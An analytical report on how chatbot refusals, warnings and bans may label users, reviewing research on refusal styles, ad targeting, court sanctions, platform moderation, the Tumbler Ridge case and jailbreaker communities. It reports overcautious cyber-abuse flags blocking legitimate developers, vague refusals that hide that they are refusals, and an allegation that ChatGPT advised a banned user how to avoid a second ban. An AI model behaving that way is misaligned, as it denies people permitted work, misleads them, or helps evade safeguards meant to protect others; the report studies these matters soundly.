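| Partial compliance | General information, with no mention of a refusal | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
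| Redirection | A refusal and an offer of something related | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Explained refusal | A refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Flat refusal | A refusal and nothing else | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Partial compliance reduced the negative reaction by more than half. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.11. One likely reason is that many participants didn't notice that the chatbot had refused. They rated the vague answers as fairly compliant and slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, although partial compliance was the only style that concealed the refusal. People who don't notice a refusal can't infer from it how the system has classified them. That may appeal to designers, but hiding a refusal is not obviously honest.

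The style of the reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, compared with 0.04% for the participant's motive. Zheng and colleagues conclude that companies should put more effort into how chatbots refuse than into detecting intent.

But the figure for motive is so low partly because it averages over refusals and full answers, where motive had opposite effects. The coefficients from the study's more detailed analysis imply that, after a flat refusal, participants with an innocent motive were about 0.7 points less satisfied than those with a malicious one and found the refusal about one point less appropriate. Zheng and colleagues report the reverse, that malicious users reacted worse to refusals, but they base this on interaction terms that, in this design, can't be separated from whether the chatbot had judged the motive correctly. Only the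 combined effect is meaningful, and it shows that people minded a mistaken refusal more than a deserved one. A false positive therefore seems to make people react somewhat worse to a refusal, though it matters much less than flat wording does.

The experiment can't show whether refusals change how people see themselves. The researchers assigned the motives, so a refusal could only imply a misjudgment of the character a participant was playing. They didn't ask participants what kind of person the chatbot seemed to take them for, and participants gave their ratings right after each reply, with no follow-up. The closest measure was the question about feeling hurt or distressed. Even after a flat refusal, the average rating was 3.5, below the midpoint of the scale, while frustration was well above it.

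Some of the questions, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, were also too innocuous for a refusal to feel personal. Someone who is refused an answer to one of these will probably conclude that the chatbot is broken.

Another reason frustration is a poor guide to labelling is that the least frustrating refusal could be the one that labels people most. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared styles of refusal in two studies and found that people disliked brief, unexplained ones most. Those refusals contain no explicit judgement of the user. An explanation makes a refusal less frustrating, but a moral explanation, the usual kind in the models that Li and colleagues tested, also gives users a clearer idea of what they are suspected of.

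### Advertisements that work as labels

The better evidence that software can change people's self-image by classifying them comes from advertising. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied behavioural targeting, in which companies choose advertisements based on people's online activity. They argued that such an advertisement acts as an "implied social label". People who know that an advertiser chose it because of their browsing will see that the advertiser has drawn a conclusion about them, and may come to agree with it.

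In the first study described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 college students spent ten minutes online and then saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told one group that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told another that it was based on their age and gender, and gave a third group no explanation. The students who were told it was based on their browsing were the most likely to think it implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and the most willing to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant.

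*Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*, by Marsden, reports an average willingness-to-buy score of 4.18 among students who believed the advertisement reflected their browsing, 3.56 among those given no explanation and 3.39 among those who believed it reflected their demographics. The first score is about 17% higher than the second. The difference between the second and third was not statistically significant, so merely believing that an advertiser had singled them out did not make students keener to buy.

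The other three studies looked more directly at self-image and behaviour. Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes one in which people rated themselves as more sophisticated after seeing an advertisement for a luxury watch that they believed matched their browsing. In another, an advertisement for an environmentally friendly speaker made people see themselves as greener, and they were then more likely to donate to an environmental charity. The donation is the most important result for looping effects because the change in self-image appears to have affected behaviour unrelated to buying the speaker.

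In the last study, an advertisement presented hot chocolate as a drink for either outdoors or indoors, and the outdoor version had no effect on people who weren't interested in outdoor activities. The researchers explained in The Conversation that someone who searches for fast food and microwave dinners will dismiss an advertisement for an expensive restaurant as a mistake. But according to Oetting, people who disliked the outdoors felt even less outdoorsy after an advertisement correctly identified them as indoor types.

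People also had to know about the targeting, and in the studies the researchers told them. Real advertisements often disclose it only with a small blue icon, which between 6% and 37% of people recognised, depending on the survey, according to figures Oetting cites. Most behavioural targeting at the time probably had no such effect on self-image, because most people didn't know it was happening.

Marsden doubts that labelling explains the results. He thinks the caption may only have reminded people of what they had been doing online, which made related thoughts and choices come to mind more easily. Psychologists call this priming. Comparison with the demographic group doesn't rule it out, since that group's caption mentioned no past behaviour. But nobody's browsing had determined which advertisement they saw, so many students may have had nothing especially sophisticated to remember. Labelling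 seems the better explanation, although both could have contributed.

### Labels that people don't want

People are happy to be sophisticated, green or outdoorsy, but they have good reason to deny being "malicious". In the master's thesis *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) tested whether an unflattering label from an algorithm could also affect self-image.

Petro asked students for their Instagram data, supposedly to train a new advertising system, and then showed them an advertisement for online fitness classes. One version welcomed people who wanted to keep up their workouts during the pandemic. The other told them that being at home was no excuse for laziness and that they should put down the crisps. Some students believed the system had matched the advertisement to their data. Others heard that the system had failed to read their data and had picked it at random. A control group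 saw no advertisement. Everyone then rated their own appearance on a scale from 1 to 4, with these average results:

- **Unflattering, supposedly personalised:** 2.01
- **Unflattering, supposedly random:** 2.62
- **Flattering, supposedly personalised:** 2.37
- **Flattering, supposedly random:** 2.30
- **No advertisement:** 2.35

Among students who saw the unflattering version, those who thought it was personalised rated their looks 0.61 points lower than those who thought it was random, a fairly large and statistically significant difference. The flattering version had no such effect. At first glance, an insult from an algorithm affected people more than a compliment did.

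I would not put much weight on this result without a larger replication. Neither of the unflattering groups differed significantly from the students who saw no advertisement, and the gap between them came partly from the unusually high ratings in the random group. Perhaps those students felt better about themselves after dismissing a rude advertisement. Each of the five groups had only about 24 people. The students who heard that the unflattering advertisement was personalised also didn't find it any more personalised than the others did, so the experiment may not have created the belief it was meant to test. Petro acknowledges this and calls the analyses of the unflattering advertisement exploratory.

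Petro also looked for an explanation but found none. Students who felt more publicly associated with the advertisement did not rate their looks differently, and students with low self-esteem were no more susceptible to it.

Research reviewed by Petro suggests that people react differently to flattering and unflattering judgements from algorithms. In interviews by Eslami and colleagues in 2018, people looked at the interests an advertising system had inferred about them. They were content with a wrong guess if it described someone they would like to be, and dissatisfied if it was unflattering. Many also searched their past behaviour for something that could justify a wrong guess. The carer might likewise reread his message to find out what made him sound like an addict.

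People can also object to being classified at all. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of advertisements for plasters from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.99 when they believed the advertisement was for everyone and 6.24 when they believed it was aimed only at Black customers. The study measured fairness, not self-image, but it shows that people can resent a classification that contains no insult.

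### From advertisements to chatbots

A refusal is easier to notice than a blue icon, but its cause is less clear. Summers and colleagues told participants that an advertisement reflected their own behaviour. A ChatGPT user often can't tell whether a blocked reply was caused by one message, earlier conversations or a rule for everyone. If the advertising results carry over, a rule that clearly applies to all users should have little effect on self-image, and a ban for something the user wrote should have more. Age prediction falls in between, because it uses behaviour to guess a demographic fact.

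A label has to be plausible to change how people see themselves, which should protect many users who are wrongly flagged. The carer knows why he asked about morphine, and nothing in his past suggests that he is a poisoner. He can reject the label and think less of the chatbot. He may change what he tells it in future, but his view of himself would stay the same.

Users may find the label "vulnerable" harder to dismiss than "malicious". Almost everyone has had a bad week, so a crisis number in reply to a gloomy message will seem at least partly fitting to many people. They also have less reason to resist it, because it isn't an accusation. This is a guess based on the advertising studies, and no experiment described here tested it on chatbot users.

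A student in the restaurant study saw one advertisement and answered questions about it soon afterwards, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day might receive the same kind of refusal for months. Repetition could make a label more convincing, or the user could conclude that the filter is crude and its refusals aren't worth taking personally.

If refusals do change how people see themselves, they are most likely to affect someone who already half believes the label. A nineteen-year-old who has spent a few evenings trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to pick locks can't dismiss the suspicion as easily as the carer can, because he has done something that fits it. Unlike the carer, he may also like being described that way.

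## Do warnings and bans make people comply or offend again?

Suppose a chatbot company warns the nineteen-year-old who asked about lock-picking and later closes his account. In criminology, deterrence theorists expect him to stop, because he now knows he can be punished for breaking the rules. Labelling theorists expect some people in his position to break more rules because of the label, which is called secondary deviance. Labelled people may lose things that gave them a reason to behave, such as a job or a good reputation, or start spending time with others who have the same label.

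Both predictions can be right about different people. It is hard to know what someone would have done without the sanction. People who are sanctioned were usually more likely to cause further trouble anyway, so simply comparing them with people who weren't sanctioned makes almost any punishment look harmful. Researchers have found better comparisons in the courts and on social media. None of the experiments below took place on an AI service.

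### After a court labels someone

The best evidence on formal labels comes from randomised trials in juvenile justice. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 trials of 7,304 young people aged 17 or under, nearly all in the United States. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to go through the juvenile justice system. The others instead received a service such as family counselling or went home without one.

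The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A positive number means more offending among those who went through the system (Petrosino and colleagues use the opposite sign).

| Outcome | Trials | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended, first follow-up | 27 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| Share who reoffended, longest follow-up | 27 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
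| Offences per person | 7 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Seriousness of offences | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| Self-reported offending | 5 | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 |

All five averages point towards more offending, though only two are statistically significant. The effects are small. If 40% of the diverted group reoffended, an effect of 0.15 would mean that roughly 47% of the processed group did. Results varied between trials by more than chance would explain. At the longest follow-up, one trial found a large increase in reoffending (0.94) and another a large decrease (0.65).

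It is hard to say how much of the average effect comes from the label. Processing looked much worse in trials that compared it with a diversion programme than in those that compared it with doing nothing, so part of the difference may be the benefit of counselling. Petrosino and colleagues also mention that the system can bring young people into contact with more deviant peers, which would make their behaviour worse even without the label.

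Florida law allows a comparison that comes closer to isolating the label's effect. Judges can put someone guilty of a felony on probation but withhold the formal conviction, so that the person keeps their civil rights and is not legally a convicted felon. Ted Chiricos and colleagues compared the two groups in 2007. According to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*, they followed 95,919 people on probation, about 60% of whom had no formal conviction. Over two years, 19% of the sample reoffended, and the rate was higher among those formally convicted. The label's effect was larger for women, white people and those with no conviction before the age of 30. Chiricos attributes this to these people having more to lose.

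The main threat to this result is that the judges chose who got the label. They presumably spared the people who seemed least likely to offend again, and court records don't contain everything a judge notices about a defendant. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants can get different outcomes depending on their judge. Among felony defendants in Virginia, a conviction without jail led to a "large and long-lasting increase in recidivism" compared with a dismissal. Jail, compared with conviction alone, reduced reoffending in the short run, probably because people in jail have few chances to offend. However, a strict judge may be more willing both to convict and to jail, so separating the two effects requires assumptions about how judges decide.

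These studies support labelling theory fairly well when the label is a criminal record, but less well when it is a closed chatbot account. Someone can lose a job because of a felony conviction, and Chiricos treats such barriers as a large part of the explanation. The nineteen-year-old would lose access to one chatbot but could use another the same evening.

### More offences, or closer watching?

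Someone with a record can also be punished more without behaving any worse. In a shorter account of the Virginia research, Humphries and colleagues point out that prosecutors may be more likely to pursue charges against a person with a recent conviction, and judges may sentence that person more harshly. A study that measures reoffending by new convictions would count any convictions that result as a change in the offender's behavior.

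In *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014) combined a long-running study of young people in Chicago with police arrest records to estimate the effects of a first arrest on later offending and on later arrests separately. Of 1,249 young people, 58 were first arrested during the study. The researchers matched 43 of them to 126 others who had not been arrested but had similar personal traits, families, friends and neighbourhoods.

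A first arrest made both further offending and further arrests more likely. But the effect on arrests was substantially larger, and most of it did not come from the extra offending. Liberman and colleagues call this "secondary sanctioning", meaning that the authorities treat a labelled person differently whether or not the person's conduct changes. The sample is small, and matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as the seriousness of the incident that led to the arrest. The comparison also excluded the 15 young people without a good match.

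Five of the juvenile trials provide a partial check because they asked the young people about their own offending. In four of the five, those who went through the system reported more offending, with effects between 0.23 and 0.32. The fifth found a large effect in the other direction, but it had lost many participants after randomisation, and Petrosino and colleagues identified it as one of two trials with serious methodological problems. So some of the increase in offending is probably real. In one of the four, official records suggested that processing had greatly reduced the share who reoffended, while the young people's own reports suggested a slight increase in offending. Closer watching can't explain that discrepancy, and official counts can be wrong in either direction.

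The increase in offending may not last. *Does it Take a School?*, a conference paper, compared South Korean teenagers arrested for the first time with similar teenagers who had not been arrested. Violent delinquency was higher in the arrested group for the first two years but not in the third.

Secondary sanctioning could easily occur on an AI service. Anthropic, for example, may apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. If the ordinary filters flag 1 in 100 of a user's messages and the more sensitive ones flag 3 in 100, recorded violations would triple even if the user kept writing the same kinds of messages. An analyst who compared the user's record before and after the change might wrongly conclude that the sanction had led the user to break the rules more often.

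### Deleted comments and suspended accounts

Sanctions on social media are much milder than a criminal record, and the evidence mostly suggests that they deter people from offending again. The most informative study, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), examined a Facebook classifier that scores comments for threats and incitement to violence. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author.

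Regression discontinuity compares people whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold with people whose comments scored just below it. The comments are very similar, so the comparison comes close to a randomised experiment. The score doesn't fully determine deletion, because other users can report a low-scoring comment and other systems can save a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. If crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.05 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.1 fewer violations.

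The data covered 412 million comments by American adults in the summer of 2022. For people with no recent violations, a deletion had these effects:

| Days since the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.19 |

Users just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments in the first week and had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted. A deletion therefore cut violations by about half and commenting by about a third. Part of the early drop in violations came from users commenting less. But by the fourth week, users who had a comment deleted were commenting almost as much as before and still breaking the rules less often.

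Labelling theorists would worry most about people with a recent violation. Facebook deleted their comment and suspended them for a day, and they too broke the rules less, with 0.28 fewer violations over 28 days. Deleting a comment also led other participants in threads with 20 comments or fewer to write fewer comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author. One likely reason is that Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments, whereas a hidden comment stayed up and its author might never have known it was hidden. That would fit the idea that people have to know about a label before it can change them. But Facebook also hid comments at a lower score than it deleted them, so the hidden comments differed from the deleted ones.

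This is strong evidence of deterrence, with some limits. The effects apply only to comments near the threshold, and someone who posts an unmistakable threat may react differently. Four weeks is also short compared with the years covered by the court studies. A more serious problem is that the researchers counted only the violations that Facebook's systems caught, so a user who kept making threats in words the classifier missed would be counted as complying. One of the three researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, which is probably why the study was possible.

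Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, found in a pre-registered Twitter experiment that just warning people about a possible suspension also reduced their hateful language for a while.

*In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) analysed two field experiments on the length of suspensions on the gaming platform Roblox, with samples of 511,304 and 262,745. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, longer suspensions curbed bad behaviour more than shorter ones but somewhat reduced how much people used the platform. Gleason wants platforms to combine them with educational measures, which might have more durable effects. Because the experiments compared suspensions of different lengths, they don't show whether suspending people at all makes some of them behave worse.

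### Does an explanation help?

A warning might deter people better if it gives a reason, since they would know what to change. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts. When moderators explained why they had removed a post, the user was less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) found that Reddit users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to post again.

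Neither result proves that the explanation caused the improvement. Moderators may explain more often when the author seems well-meaning, and forums that explain their decisions may also have clearer rules.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied how users react to removals. They used 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 to estimate how likely each user was to self-censor, resist or comply. They defined self-censorship as an unusually steep drop in posting, resistance as moderators having to act on an unusually high share of the user's later posts, and compliance as neither of these.

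Resistance was uncommon, and the typical user had no further removals, regardless of who had moderated them. Bots produced the most compliance and the least self-censorship. Shared "modteam" accounts, which represent a forum's moderators as a group, produced the most self-censorship. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to team accounts being impersonal, but bots are impersonal too. Another possible explanation is that a bot seems to apply the same rule to everybody, so its message is less of a judgement about the user. Bots probably also handle more of the trivial cases, such as badly formatted titles, which are easy to fix and not embarrassing.

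Detailed explanations and direct personal address reduced resistance after routine violations but could increase it after serious ones, where appeals to the good of others worked better. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and offence, and 33 remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so the details need replication. If the pattern holds, a detailed explanation might reassure the carer who asked about morphine but irritate someone who really had asked for help with an attack.

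The definition of compliance is also broad enough to include both people who learned to follow the rules and people who learned to avoid moderators' attention. Zhou and colleagues note a similar problem in earlier research on explanations, where it is unclear whether people who kept posting had accepted the rules or found a way around them.

### The users who get worse

Warnings can reduce violations on average even if some users get worse. Suppose 100 users each break a rule once a week. If, after a warning, 95 of them break it half as often and five break it three times as often, total violations fall from 100 to 62.5 a week. The company would reasonably call the warning a success, and for spam or rudeness it would be right. For violence, the five users who got worse matter more than the average, because a few people can do most of the harm.

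Research on community bans suggests that such groups exist. In 2020 Reddit closed a large number of forums at once, in what users called the Great Ban. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on the event, which found that many of the most active contributors left Reddit, casual users changed how they wrote, and a small but notable group responded with highly toxic comments. Reddit had already restricted one of the closed forums, r/The_Donald, and those restrictions seem to have increased polarisation among its users.

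Tessa and colleagues then tried to predict the reactions of 16,828 people affected by the Great Ban, using 753 characteristics that included past activity, writing style and psychological traits. A small set was consistently useful, and changes in activity and toxicity were easier to predict than changes in the range of forums people used. But the method estimates what share of a group will react in a given way, so a company could use it to foresee that some users would react badly to a ban, but not to reliably identify which ones.

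These studies compare people before and after a ban, so other events at the time could have influenced the results. People who left Reddit may have calmed down or moved their worst behaviour elsewhere, and data from Reddit alone can't show which. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of 25 moderation actions between 2015 and 2023, lists such migration among the known adverse effects. A community ban removes a meeting place and affects everyone there, whatever they wrote, so community bans provide weaker evidence than suspensions about the effects of labelling individuals.

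Some people don't appear to change after an individual suspension. *I'll be back* (2021) examined accounts that Twitter had suspended and later restored, and found that the emotional tone of their tweets was similar before and after. This doesn't fit either theory well, though the restored accounts were a small and unusual group, and may have included people Twitter had suspended by mistake, who had nothing to correct.

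*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) concludes from this literature that no action works uniformly across users and situations, and recommends gradual, personalised moderation. This is sensible advice for reducing the average number of violations, but it requires the platform to keep more information about each user and judge more people individually, which creates more person-level labels.

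### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in 2025. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She killed her mother and stepbrother at home, and an educational assistant and five pupils aged 11 to 13 at her former school.

Most public information about OpenAI's decision comes from people suing the company. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) summarises the lawsuit that British Columbia filed in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Citing reporting by the Wall Street Journal and whistleblowers, the province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff identified Van Rootselaar's activity in June 2025, after conversations about gun violence, and recommended contacting the police. It alleges that the company's leaders did not follow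 this recommendation and only deactivated her account. OpenAI has maintained that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the authorities.

More than 30 victims' families and survivors have brought separate cases in California. British Columbia wants damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. According to the province's lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The company has since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible.

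Little is known about what Van Rootselaar did after the ban. The province alleges that she kept using ChatGPT through another account. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays an investigative report that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding a second ban. If both claims are true, the ban did not even keep her off the service, which it should have done whether or not it changed her mind. The new account would also have started without the old one's history, so her label may not have carried over.

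The ban did not necessarily contribute to the killings. They would count as secondary deviance only if the ban led her to commit violence she would not otherwise have committed. The conversations about guns came before the ban and were the reason for it. The ban may have made her angrier or more isolated, or it may have delayed her or made no difference. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and nobody can observe what she would have done in those months with her account open.

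The claim that a police report would have prevented the attack has the same problem. Officers might have found grounds to intervene, and that possibility is a serious reason to want a report. They might also have spoken to her, found nothing they could act on, and left. The lawsuits may reveal what the police already knew and what powers they had, which would make one of these outcomes look more likely, but they can't establish what would have happened after a report.

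This case is also subject to selection bias. The public knows about the account because its owner killed people. People who lost their accounts over violent conversations and then hurt nobody don't make the news, so we can't count how often violence follows a ban, let alone how often a ban causes it.

OpenAI could compare users just above and just below its own thresholds, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did at Facebook, but killings are too rare for this to show reliably whether reports to the police prevent them. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 flagged users would go on to kill someone, and that telling the police would halve that risk. Among 10,000 reported users and 10,000 unreported ones, the expected numbers of killers would be 0.5 and 1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

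## Why do some users call themselves jailbreakers?

The nineteen-year-old who lost his account over lock-picking may not think of himself as malicious. He may prefer to call what he was doing jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent, and some people who look for jailbreaks call themselves jailbreakers.

### From an activity to a kind of person

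Before people spoke of jailbreaking chatbots, early iPhone owners "jailbroke" their phones to change the background picture or install pirated software. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began to post screenshots of chatbot jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, though the activity still had no settled name. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 of the people involved that winter, from a distinguished engineer to someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The interviewees came across as curious, out for fun and not malicious, but people with worse aims would have had little reason to post in public or agree to an interview.

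VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* describes how someone known as Pliny started a group on Discord, a chat platform, in May 2023 so that jailbreakers could pool their efforts. The group gave jailbreakers their equivalent of Hacking's "split" bar within about six months of ChatGPT's release.

There were also contests and jobs. In HackAPrompt, a global competition, entrants tried to make a model print a boastful phrase at ten levels of difficulty. AI companies urgently needed people for red teams, which attack a system to find its faults. Inie and colleagues report that developers were already learning from the jailbreakers' public posts. Pliny now helps lead BT6, which the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) introduces as a "28-operator white-hat hacker collective". White-hat hackers look for weaknesses so that someone can fix them.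 The introduction also mentions, apparently to Pliny's credit, that Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic.

Jailbreakers mostly named themselves, whereas psychiatrists supplied the category of multiple personality and patients came to fit it. OpenAI warns users about "cyber abuse" or suspicious activity, so a person can be flagged without ever having heard the word "jailbreaker", or proudly call themselves one without ever having been flagged by a classifier.

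### Who tries, and why

Most people who try to get round a refusal probably don't belong to any such community. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. They asked, without using the word "jailbreak", whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request and, if so, whether the person had tried to make it answer anyway.

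About a quarter of the 906 people had tried jailbreaking a chatbot, 114 of them once and 117 several times. Three reasons were about equally common. 129 people wanted to explore what the chatbot could do or where its limits were, 121 wanted entertainment, and 120 wanted particular information. Some people gave more than one reason. Two added reasons of their own. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misread the request and "I was doing nothing wrong".

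Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behavior and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead. A company that treated all 231 people as adversaries would probably be wrong about most of them.

In Grosse and Ebert's survey, men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking a chatbot (32% against 16%). People who rated themselves as good with chatbots were also more likely to have tried it, as were very new and very long-standing users. Age made no significant difference after correction for multiple testing. But when Grosse and Ebert put such characteristics into a single regression model, none reliably predicted who had tried it. The gap between men and women may partly reflect what they use chatbots for, since many more of the men used them in their free time out of curiosity or for fun.

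These are self-reports from mid-2024, and chatbots have changed a lot since. The share of people who try today could be higher or lower.

### Does a refusal make people try?

At first sight, the survey suggests that it does. Of the 338 people who reported a refusal and answered yes or no when asked whether they had tried to get round it, 231 (68%) said yes.

The survey asked only people who had reported a refusal whether they had tried to overturn it. This makes sense, since nobody else had a refusal to overturn. But it means the survey has no comparison group, so the link between refusals and attempts comes from the design of the questionnaire.

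A better survey could find a real correlation between being refused and calling oneself a jailbreaker without showing that refusals cause people to adopt the label. People who like testing limits ask for stranger things, so they get more refusals. Someone who sets out to jailbreak a chatbot for fun needs it to refuse first, so the wish to jailbreak leads to the refusal.

The survey also had no questions about whether a company had warned or banned respondents, or what they thought a refusal implied about them. Many of the 120 who wanted particular information had a simpler reason to try again, which was that they still wanted it.

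### Security work flagged as abuse

People who attack software for a living, or who write the code that attackers would most like to get into, may object strongly to being treated as suspects. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains that they are hard to classify because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to use them. OpenAI warned that while it adjusted its classifiers, they might affect legitimate developers and security professionals. It also says it may temporarily revoke access for customers who reach the models through their own software if suspicious activity passes a set threshold.

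Users began complaining almost at once. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a February thread on OpenAI's developer forum about a new coding model, one user accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity". The user also quoted a response in which OpenAI said that people could regain the model by verifying their identity, and that it planned to notify users when it had rerouted them. Because those notices were still only planned, some users had presumably lost the model they chose without the software telling them why.

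More complaints followed in August. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a subscriber said they had been doing simple development work, including on a web page editor, and could not tell from the email what had caused the warning. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another developer asked which prompt had triggered a warning, which rule it had broken and what to avoid in future. That post lists logins, exports and backups as routine things to build. Attackers would also be interested in these, which might explain some mistaken flags.

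Outsiders can't verify these allegations because they can't see the prompts or the scores, and someone who really had been attacking websites could write the same post. The second developer, who had found similar complaints from others, said he couldn't judge individual cases. Forum posts also can't show how often warnings are wrong, because people who think a warning was fair have little reason to post.

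OpenAI admits to one mistake in verifying which users to trust. Its help page on the programme says that it corrected a technical issue and removed access from the affected accounts, and adds, "This was our error". It asked those users to apply again, without promising to approve them. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a forum thread from August, people who said they were previously verified researchers described being stuck in a loop of failed checks. It is unclear whether the same fault was responsible. The claims about which users OpenAI classified as abusers remain unproven.

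### From suspect to trusted researcher

Verified access gives people a way to replace an unfavourable label with a favourable one. OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added levels for people who could verify that they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

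The programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* describes Blue as for defensive work and Red as for advanced, authorised testing. Someone approved for Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but needs Red to get fewer from Astra. Two people can send the same request to the same model and get different replies because of what OpenAI has decided about them. Approved users still face some blocks and must follow all the usage rules.

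Verification confirms a user's identity and makes the account harder to steal, but it doesn't show what the user intends to do. People may still behave better when a company knows their legal name.

The requirements for individuals leave out a good many people who might have honest reasons to ask. Organisations go through a separate process.

| Requirement for individuals | Whom it can leave out |
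|---|---|
| Aged 18 or over | Teenagers who are learning about security |
| A supported region | Researchers who live elsewhere |
| An eligible paid plan | Hobbyists and students who don't pay |
| A government identity document | People without one, or unwilling to show it |
| A physical security key | People who rely on a passkey stored on a phone or computer |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports the identity document requirement, and OpenAI's help page lists the others. The security key rule applied to existing members from 1 October 2026. A member who stops meeting it can lose the approval and the favourable label, and have to verify again.

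People who fail identity verification may not find out why. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. One user in the August thread quoted his rejection message: "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time". The wording covers problems such as a blurred photograph or a country that OpenAI doesn't serve, but an anxious applicant could easily think that OpenAI suspects them of something.

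The programme is also a poor fit for the best-known jailbreakers. The podcast with Pliny altered the guests' voices to protect their identities, and people that careful about anonymity may not want to send an AI company their passports, so they could be doing useful security work and never qualify as trusted.

Verifying some users can make the remaining users look more suspicious. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about hacking, and 50 of them (5%) mean harm. If 600 of the harmless people become verified, those 50 make up 12.5% of the 400 unverified users. This is selection and not looping, because nobody's intentions have changed. But a seventeen-year-old who wants to learn about security and is too young to verify now belongs to a group that deserves more suspicion than before.

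### How much of this is looping?

"Jailbreaker" is an interactive kind in Hacking's sense. People know the name, some adopt it, and they do things under it that would make little sense without it, such as joining a jailbreakers' group or publicly turning down a company's challenge. The people who use the name have probably also changed its meaning. The word was once associated with pirated phone software but now appears in the introduction to a white-hat collective. This is a reasonable case for a loop in the word's public meaning, though it rests on a few prominent people and how the media describe them.

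The case that safety classifiers cause a looping effect is weaker. Companies can train on people's jailbreak attempts, but nobody has shown that being flagged turns people into jailbreakers. People can have the motives reported in the survey, such as the enjoyment of testing a chatbot's limits, without any company having called them malicious.

Asking whether the behaviour would continue without the classifier is less useful here than in most cases, because jailbreaking consists of beating safeguards and would stop without them, however much the person had changed. A better sign of change would be whether the person still identified as a jailbreaker, kept the same friends, and looked for something else to break.

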